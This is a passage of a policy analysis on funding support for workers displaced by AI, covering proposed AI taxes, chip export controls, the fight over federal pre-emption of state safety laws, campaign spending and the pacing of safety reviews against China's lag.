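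A cash payment to everyone is easier to postpone, because Congress could pass the law now and have the payments start only if the job market got much worse. The choice of trigger would matter, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If 5 million workers lost their jobs and gave up looking, the rate would rise only from 4.2% to 4.3%, and the longer benefits in Wyden's bill, which depend on that rate, would not begin. A better trigger would be the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, which would fall whether or not those who lost their jobs kept looking.

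## Who pays for worker support

If AI displaced 5 million American workers in a year, supporting them could cost about $200 billion. The token tax now before Congress would raise only a small part of that at its starting rate, so most of the money would have to come from general taxation, at least at first.

### What a year of support would cost

This estimate assumes that each worker earned $60,000, like the claims handler in the earlier examples, and draws half of that in benefits for a full year. Half of the workers then take a lower-paid job and collect $10,000 in wage insurance, the most that TAA paid. Half take a course that costs $10,000. Wage insurance and training therefore each cost an average of $5,000 per worker.

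In the low case, AI displaces 500,000 people a year, about 0.3% of the labour force and roughly three times the rate at which employers attributed job cuts to AI in 2026. In the high case, it displaces 5 million a year, or 3%.

| | Average cost per displaced worker | Low case (500,000 workers) | High case (5 million workers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $30,000 | $15 billion | $150 billion |
| Wage insurance | $5,000 | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |
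| Training | $5,000 | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |
| Total | $40,000 | $20 billion | $200 billion |

The high figure is about 0.6% of American economic output. Benefits make up three-quarters of it, so the total depends mostly on how long people are out of work and how much of their pay the government replaces. If people found jobs after six months on average, the total would fall to $12.5 billion in the low case and $125 billion in the high case. If benefits replaced 75% of pay for the full year, it would rise to $27.5 billion and $275 billion. Existing unemployment insurance would cover some of the cost. The estimate leaves out administration and lost tax revenue. The cost would recur every year that displacement continued.

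### General taxation and employers' contributions

A cost of $200 billion comes to $1,250 for each of the roughly 160 million income tax returns that Americans file each year, though better-paid people would pay more. If Congress borrowed the money, future taxpayers would bear the cost. Higher taxes on income and profits slightly discourage work and investment across the whole economy, not just in AI. Moving servers abroad doesn't help anyone avoid personal income tax, but companies can shift profits to tax havens.

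AI could also reduce the revenue from existing taxes. An unmarried claims handler earning $60,000 and the insurer together pay about $14,200 a year in federal income and payroll taxes. Suppose the insurer replaces the handler with an AI service that costs $20,000. Its profit rises by about $44,600, including the payroll tax it no longer pays, and corporation tax at 21% takes about $9,400 of that. The AI developer owes tax on its $20,000 only if it makes a profit. If it doesn't, federal revenue from the job falls by about a third, at least until the insurer's shareholders pay tax on their dividends or gains.

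In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) conclude that governments will have to shift the main burden of taxation away from labour. (According to a disclosure in *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and the company had no input.) Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution would also reform taxes on capital generally, because they expect a special AI tax to slow adoption without raising enough money.

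The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* disputes the idea that capital is undertaxed. It puts the top federal rate at about 40% for both capital and labour, and attributes the apparent difference mostly to timing. Even if that is right, a tax that shareholders pay years later doesn't help a government pay benefits now.

A payroll tax funds unemployment insurance, and employers usually pay a higher rate if many of their former workers have claimed benefits. But the tax often applies to only a small part of each salary. In 2025 California taxed only the first $7,000, at up to 6.2%, for a maximum of $434 per employee. The insurer that cut its staff from 100 handlers to 72 would pay at most about $31,000 a year for the remaining 72. If the other 28 each collected the state's maximum of $11,700, their benefits would cost about $328,000.

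Taxing the first $60,000 at the same rate would raise the insurer's contribution to about $268,000. Employers tend to pass the average cost of this tax on to workers through lower wages, but a firm that pays more tax than its competitors finds this harder. The tax doesn't depend on where the computing takes place or whose model the firm uses. Its main drawback is that it makes people more expensive to employ than AI.

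### A tax on tokens

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced on 6 August, a large AI company would pay a tax of 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever was higher. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that these rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise when unemployment is higher. The bill uses U-4 to measure unemployment, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Unlike the usual rate, U-4 also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there are no jobs for them.

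In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar says that calculating the tax in two ways stops companies from lowering it by redefining a token. The token figure is higher only if the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times what customers paid for them, which could happen at a developer with many free users.

A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, roughly the annualised rate OpenAI had reached by the end of 2025, would owe $600 million under a 3% tax. That would support 15,000 workers at $40,000 each. The tax would need about $667 billion of AI sales a year to cover even the low case of $20 billion. The bill would also spend the money differently, through a new Work Protection Administration that would give grants to states, cities, non-profits and others to create jobs in areas such as housing and child care. According to PRIA's summary, up to 20% of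 the fund could go to training each year.

Customers would probably bear most of the tax, because every large developer would owe it and could raise prices together. Casar wants the tax to slow job losses as well as raise money. The starting rate would do little to slow job losses, since it would raise the price of the AI service that replaces a claims handler only from $20,000 to $20,600. The rate would have to be 200% for the service to cost as much as the handler's salary. A rate that high would also discourage uses of AI that help people do their jobs.

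Economists also object to taxing something that businesses use to produce other things. If a software company pays tax on its AI and an insurer that buys the software pays tax on its own AI, both taxes end up in the price of an insurance policy. Korinek and Lockwood therefore distinguish AI services sold to final users from AI that businesses use in production. Casar replies that a tax on AI grows with the problem, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI.

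Linking the tax to unemployment has a similar advantage. Serena Booth, a computer scientist quoted in Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), points out that the tax will raise little if the predictions of mass job loss are wrong. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, so a banking crisis could increase the tax on AI even if AI had displaced no workers.

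### Senator Kelly's three taxes

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced on 24 September 2026, would tax digital advertising revenue at 5%, the "excess profits" of AI companies at 50%, and AI use. The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. The $30 billion would cover the low case for 18 months, so support could begin before the taxes had raised much.

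The fund would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous pay for 26 weeks. The claims handler would receive $22,500 over that period, about twice California's maximum. The fund would also pay for training, small-business programmes and paid routes into work that depends on human judgement and physical presence. Kelly's office gave Roll Call no estimate of the revenue, and the bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it.

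The advertising tax may be the most dependable of the three. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, put American digital advertising revenue at about $259 billion in 2024. A 5% tax on all of it would raise about $13 billion, but Kelly's tax would cover only the largest companies. Advertisers would probably pay much of it through higher prices. The tax would not depend on whether a company's AI displaced workers, and developers without advertising revenue would owe nothing.

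The usage tax would affect prices and AI adoption much as Casar's would. The excess profits tax is better aimed at the winners from AI, because it exempts normal profits and shareholders would bear most of it. If the law counted $6 billion of a company's $10 billion profit as normal, the company would owe half of the remaining $4 billion, or $2 billion. But most specialised AI companies don't yet make a profit (Reason, 2026), so they would owe nothing. Investors might also put less money into risky projects if the government took half of an unusually large gain but didn't share the losses.

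### Moving computing abroad and using open weights

How easily a company can avoid an AI tax depends on what is taxed. Representative Andrea Salinas proposes charging large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. A company could avoid the charge by building in Canada, but the saving might not justify the move, because a one-gigawatt data centre running constantly would owe about $88 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of its chips.

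Senator Wyden's staff have proposed ending tax breaks for data centres and adding a tax on their operators' gross receipts. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, quoted by Leddy, warn that such measures could drive investment overseas because they don't apply to foreign data centres.

A tax on sales to American customers avoids much of this problem. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues for charging at the point of sale, so that the tax depends on where the user is rather than where the model is hosted. An insurer could still avoid the tax by having a foreign subsidiary handle the claims with AI and send back only the decisions. That would be worthwhile at a tax rate of 30%, but probably not at 3%.

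Open-weight models are harder to tax. An insurer that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers doesn't buy any tokens. Casar's bill would make the insurer pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Somebody would then have to decide whether AI caused a job cut, and this kind of question is what made Trade Adjustment Assistance so slow. The insurer could say it cut staff because it had lost customers. The tax office would also have to put a value on tokens that nobody had sold, although it could use the prices that hosting companies charge for the same model.

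A company can reduce its excess profits tax by placing its patents or software in a low-tax country and having its American business pay to use them. These payments move the profit abroad even if every server stays in the United States.

### Public ownership of AI companies

Senator Sanders's proposed *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would collect a tax in shares instead of cash. A company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the total. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million, and an investor who owned 1% would then own 0.5%. Because the tax would require no cash, even a company that was losing money could pay it.

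The fund could pay out up to 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion if it were worth $7 trillion, as Sanders claims. That would more than cover the high case if Congress spent it on displaced workers instead of $1,000 payments to everyone.

Getting that cash could be difficult. A company that reinvests all its profits pays no dividends, and the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares. LPE Project, which supports the idea, suggests that the government could borrow against the shares. Taxpayers would then have to repay the debt if the shares lost their value.

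Existing shareholders would bear the initial cost, but the bill would also affect new investment. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the government an equal number for free. Selling 1 million shares to pay for a data centre would mean issuing 2 million. This would give founders a strong reason to set up abroad. Moving only the servers wouldn't avoid the tax, since it applies to the company. A developer that gave away its weights and earned less than $200 million would be exempt.

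A smaller stake would do less harm to investment. At the same valuation, 5% of each company would be worth about $700 billion and would still provide $35 billion a year, enough for the low case. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, the law professor whose work inspired the bill, says in GW Today's *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?* that he never specified a rate.

### The government's share of chip sales to China

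The US government already has one way to raise money from AI chips. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, including Nvidia's H20. In December President Trump set the share at 25% for the H200.

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act bars BIS from charging for licence applications. A payment that a company must make to get a licence is hard to distinguish from a tax, though the administration could describe the 15% as voluntary. Nvidia and AMD were in the best position to challenge it in court, but they wanted the licences. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment.

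The administration collects the 25% through an import tariff. On 14 January 2026, the day before the H200 rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips under a 1962 national security law. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres but covers chips going from Taiwan to China, which have to enter the United States for laboratory testing before Nvidia can export them. This is legally safer than an open export tax, but a court could still find that the tariff is an export tax in practice, because it falls mainly on chips that are about to leave the country.

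The tariff would raise $5.5 billion, enough to support about 137,500 displaced workers, if Nvidia and AMD delivered all of the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026, at an assumed $25,000 each. Hardly any of the chips have arrived, so the tariff has probably raised very little. Customs duties go into the Treasury's general fund, and the administration has announced no plan to set any of this money aside for workers. The tariff discourages sales to China, but it also gives the government a financial reason to approve them.

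### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic recommends investment accounts for every American, starting while unemployment is still around 5%. The government would build on the accounts it already provides for newborn children, and shares in AI companies could provide part of the funding. People could spend the money on retraining or moving house. Anthropic also supports wage insurance, and tax credits for companies that adopt AI but move their workers into new roles instead of dismissing them.

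The framework discusses new taxes only for its most severe scenario, in which unemployment exceeds historical peaks. It lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use as possibilities, along with a public wealth fund, but Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Sanders's bill cites Anthropic as having proposed such a fund, which overstates how firm Anthropic's current position is. Dario Amodei has personally gone further, suggesting a 3% tax on revenue from model use and saying it was against his economic interest, according to Osmonbekov.

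OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, and Sanders's bill quotes the proposal. Sam Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies, which falls well short of supporting a 50% stake. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Fortune asked whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership.

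Both companies have a lot to gain from the details of these proposals. A 3% tax would cost them little if all their competitors paid it too and customers absorbed it, and Anthropic's tax credits would reward businesses for adopting AI. Under Anthropic's plan, taxpayers would fund most of the early support, and developers might face special taxes only after unemployment had reached record levels. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) noted in June that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Putting some of those shares into every American's account would spread the gains from AI more widely, but it would also give millions of voters a reason to oppose rules that might lower the share price.

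## Political feasibility

In early December 2026, chip controls were closer to becoming federal law than either of the other tools. Leaders of both parties had agreed to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, which passes every year. A dispute over whether a federal law should replace state laws was holding up safety rules. Worker transition support was furthest from passing, even though most Americans say they want it.

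### How chip controls got into the defence bill

A few large companies bear most of the cost of chip controls and have good reason to lobby against them. According to Eastland, Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. The controls are meant to protect national security, which no company earns money from, so they depend on members of Congress who are concerned about China.

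In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act removed from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Within weeks, the administration agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Despite this support, the bill did not get through the full House, which passed its version of the NDAA in July without a comparable ban.

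The Nvidia scandal gave the bill new momentum. On 8 November Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. He resigned four days later, and Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the following days. The board reinstated him by 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors, according to Lau and colleagues. Jensen Huang says he never believed she was a spy. Trump's intervention may have mattered more in Congress than the affair. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, reports that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer cited the reinstatement as a reason to act on chip exports, while Republican leader John Thune called new limits highly probable.

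On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Both parties were hostile. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "our national security was jeopardized", and Democrat Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let it happen (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Shortly before the hearing, Scott had become the last lawmaker to approve adding the three chip bills to the NDAA. The White House usually lobbies for final changes while negotiators combine the House and Senate versions, but this time the bills came through with few changes.

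A veto looks unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants more defence spending and money for the Iran war, so he will have to sign almost anything in the bill. Trump has also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. That was before news of Scott's approval, so the odds have probably improved. But as of 4 December neither chamber had voted on the final bill. A dispute over its size could delay it, because Trump insists that his $1.5 trillion defence request "cannot be cut", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

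Even if the bills passed, Congress would have only partial control over chip sales. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced, Congress could block a proposed licence by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. An outright ban on certain chips would constrain him much more, but BIS would still have to enforce it, and the administration is divided over enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly led criticism of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's handling of it, while the White House publicly backs Lutnick.

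### The fight over state safety laws

The main dispute over safety rules is whether federal law should pre-empt, or override, state law. Technology companies have pushed for pre-emption because states have passed AI laws faster than Congress. In 2025 Republicans tried to put a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

The administration then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission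 sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state AI laws.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that neither the president nor the commission can erase state AI laws. EPIC's claim about the president is well supported, because a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. But federal pressure can weaken state laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

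The White House also intervened in Utah, where Republican state representative Doug Fiefia had proposed a frontier safety bill much like California's law. The White House told the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the June primary, with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

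The Great American AI Act, a congressional discussion draft from June 2026, would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group immediately criticized the plan for doing too little about dangerous models. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the preemption. The 269-page draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, so its sponsors split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena.

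The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Trahan's outline of 19 November instead proposes "floor preemption", under which any state law that protects people more than the federal act would survive. The bill's 72-hour limit for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day limit, but a state could set a 24-hour limit. If a state allowed 10 days but required developers to report many more kinds of incident, a court would probably have to decide whether that law was "more protective".

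The outline drops much of what made the bill attractive to industry and Republicans. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists avoiding a patchwork of state rules among the bill's original aims. The outline also adds stricter oversight, under which the Commerce Department would eventually assign assessors to the largest developers. Trahan's Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes as of 1 December.

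### One national rule or many state rules

Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that companies operating nationwide need consistent rules. In a December debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use for this. He also warned that small companies might leave states where compliance was too difficult.

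CCIA's own economist estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but no independent estimate supports that figure. About $561 billion of it (94%) is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That revenue depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much output would rise with faster adoption.

The patchwork argument is reasonable for AI laws in general, since states enacted 131 in 2025 alone, by CCIA's count. It is much weaker for frontier safety laws, because only three states have them, and those laws are similar and mostly exempt small companies.

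Fiefia argues that states can test different approaches and respond faster than Congress. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed freeze. The state lawmakers who opposed it also feared that companies would use the clause to challenge other state laws in court. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, would accept a common national standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections.

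Fiefia agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The two sides therefore disagree less about who should regulate frontier models than about what happens if the federal rules are weak or go out of date. A federal floor that lets states set stricter rules is the safer choice, because Congress may take years to correct a mistake. The drawback is that developers could face tougher requirements in some states.

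The EU has shown that a single rulebook doesn't guarantee stable rules. In July 2026, it postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028, days before the first were due to apply. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed weren't ready. The EU did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Colorado's original law also covered AI in decisions like hiring, so both governments backed away from rules that affected many ordinary businesses. Laws that apply only to a few large developers may be easier to keep.

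### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies and their investors disagree about regulation, and they funded opposing political networks in the midterms. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Another, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

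| Network | Spending in the 2026 elections | Congressional candidates backed | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races undecided |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published days after the election. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

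The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety. Brockman then dropped plans to donate another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Republican Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, and she lost a seat her party had expected to hold.

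White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. This is weak evidence about AI money, because the crypto industry spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone and Republicans were losing almost everywhere. Candidates who win may still oppose their backers on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulation.

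Money may be more useful for blocking bills than for winning elections, because a bill needs the approval of both chambers and the president, and opponents can stop it at any one of those steps.

### What voters said

Estimates of how many votes AI decided depend on how pollsters asked. In an October NBC poll, 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found after the election that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But in NBC's exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

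These results can all be right. Someone who votes mainly on the cost of living may still be angry about data centres because of their electricity bill. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but the networks have shared exit polls in past elections, so this may not be separate evidence.

Opposition to data centres is also weak evidence of support for safety rules. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed building one in their community, including 52% of Republicans. When asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, while only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. NBC's exit poll is better evidence of demand for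 regulation, because two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, although this question didn't ask what the government should do.

On election day, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. A month later, on 3 December, Trump signed a bipartisan law that speeds up federal approval of infrastructure projects, which the White House says will allow more data centres. But the law also addresses one of voters' complaints by requiring new data centres to have a plan to pay for the extra electricity demand or build their own power supply (Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*).

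Trump presented the law as a way to compete with China, his usual argument for building AI quickly. The argument seems to have given little help to Republican candidates. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "beat China" did not resonate with voters where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

### Why worker support has moved so little

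Nearly 80% of Americans said in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll that it was extremely or very important to protect workers in the age of AI, according to CBS News. The question was easy to agree with because it mentioned no tax, programme or cost. As of early December, Congress had passed none of the main worker bills.

The people who would gain most from worker transition support are hard to organise because few of them know yet that AI will take their jobs. Those who would pay for it, such as AI developers and large advertising companies, already know they would. The two big campaign networks fought over regulation, not unemployment benefits. Unions could organise the affected workers, and Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard young union members in Michigan worry about spending years learning skills that AI might make useless. But he concedes that there is no "robust policy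 response" yet.

The bills that only require companies to report AI-related job losses have the best prospects of passing. They cost little, and one of them, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, has both a Republican sponsor, Josh Hawley, and a Democratic one.

A sudden rise in unemployment could quickly increase support in Congress for aid to workers. In March 2020 the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a pandemic relief act that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Gradual job losses concentrated among young office workers would put much less pressure on Congress, even if the eventual total were large.

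### What changes in January

From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor of either chamber. They will also be able to issue subpoenas, so Nvidia and the Commerce Department can expect more investigations whatever happens to the NDAA. The new House will include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado. The table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats, with 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, stay united.

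| Route to law | Senate votes needed | Republican votes needed | President's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 60 to end debate | 4 senators | Required |
| Budget reconciliation | Simple majority | None | Required |
| Overriding a veto | 67, plus 290 in the House | 11 senators and 31 representatives | Not required |

Reconciliation is a procedure for taxes and spending that opponents can't block by prolonging debate. Democrats could use it to pass a token tax and longer unemployment benefits without any Republican votes, but not most safety rules, because audits and incident reports have little direct effect on the budget. Safety rules would probably need votes from at least four Republican senators. If Obernolte rejects the revised FRONTIER Act, those votes will be harder to find.

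Trump will still be able to veto any of these bills. He is more likely to accept a safety law that overrides state laws, but Trahan's revision mostly gives up that override. If negotiators drop the chip bills from this year's NDAA, supporters can try again with next year's, when Democrats will chair the committees.

Democrats also disagree among themselves about who should write AI laws. Several want a special committee because many existing committees share responsibility for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled one out, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their authority.

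States may act before Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. If some of them pass safety laws that differ from California's, the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws will become more accurate, and AI companies will have more reason to accept a federal law they now consider too strict.

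## Combining the tools

In early December 2026, the chip bills seemed likely to pass before federal safety rules or worker support. That order would matter because the tools affect one another. For example, chip controls may give American developers more time for safety checks, but competition pushes them to use that time for the next release unless a rule stops them.

### Using a lead for safety checks

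Suppose a law made American developers wait 30 or 90 days for testing whenever a model advanced the frontier. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months in general capability and by up to seven months in cyber skills. Counting 30 days as a month, the table shows how much of that lead would remain if each review also delayed work on the next model and Chinese developers maintained their pace.

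| Delay | Starting from a four-month lead | Starting from a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One 30-day review | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| One 90-day review | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |
| Two 90-day reviews | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead |

Most reviews would set developers back less than this, because a developer can work on its next model while testers examine the finished one. A review before release mainly delays sales. It also delays distillation, because outsiders can't copy a model's answers until they can use the model. Chinese developers might therefore slow down a little too.

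Limiting a developer's own use of a new model slows development more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, but could use it for safety work. Researchers would still have the previous model. If the new one made their work 20% faster, a 90-day wait would set them back 15 days, because they could have done the same work with it in 75 days. If it doubled their speed, the wait would set them back 45 days.

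A single company has less room to wait than the country as a whole. Amodei says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, or about a third of a four-month lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original schedule. It also quotes Amodei's estimate that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably used up "a significant chunk" of Anthropic's lead of several months. Chip controls don't protect a cautious American developer from an American rival, so developers can safely use the lead over China only if they all have to wait.

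The lead is also short compared with the time that safety research may need. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of four to seven months would not provide that much time, so the rest would have to come from a wider lead or from China slowing down too.

### If chip controls did not create the lead

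Some Chinese executives blame the controls. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi of Tencent's cloud business, who in 2025 called limited computing resources "the most severe problem". It also quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that chip bans were the problem and money never had been. But Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese start-ups to limited capital as well as export controls. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate, credits the controls "in significant part" for Chinese chips falling further behind, a claim about chips rather than models. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, called access to chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. That can be true even if money or experience explains more of the gap.

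If American developers lead mainly for reasons other than chip controls, they can still use the lead for safety checks. But the argument that the country should accept the cost of the controls to get safer AI then fails, because tightening or loosening them would change the time available for those checks very little.

The cause of the lead also affects how long it would survive a pause. A Chinese developer that is short of chips can't speed up just because American developers have stopped. One that mainly lacks know-how could quickly catch up with the latest American release by copying it, but would then have to do its own research to get ahead. In either case, the United States would probably keep its lead through a 30-day review, and through a 90-day review if work on the next model continues. Repeated 90-day halts would need a wider lead or Chinese agreement.

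### Chips for buyers who meet security standards

A government can also use access to chips as a reward. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, approved companies would have received chips on easier terms if they accepted security conditions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe two kinds of approval. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could have applied once for permission to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Other companies could have applied for permission to build in specified places, unless they were based in an embargoed country.

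This approach is promising because data centres keep buying new chips. Suppose an operator in Malaysia orders 10,000 B200s. BIS could license 5,000, then inspect the operator's customer records and its protection of model weights before licensing the rest. An operator that failed the inspection would have few alternatives, since Huawei's total output this year is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. This leverage will weaken if Huawei's output grows.

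BIS never tested these conditions in practice, and some suit chip licences better than others. An operator can control who enters the building and who rents the machines, but it usually can't tell whether a customer's model would help someone make a weapon. Developers are better placed to test models, so they should keep that duty. Licences also wouldn't cover the data centres in the United States where American developers do much of their training.

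Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* applies the idea to whole countries. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking machines among themselves, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. Other countries could join by accepting the same standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Access to chips is a strong incentive to join, but each condition gives some governments a reason to stay out and buy from China. Friendly governments objected to the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers, so a coalition would need to give them a say in the standards.

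### Using the same information more than once

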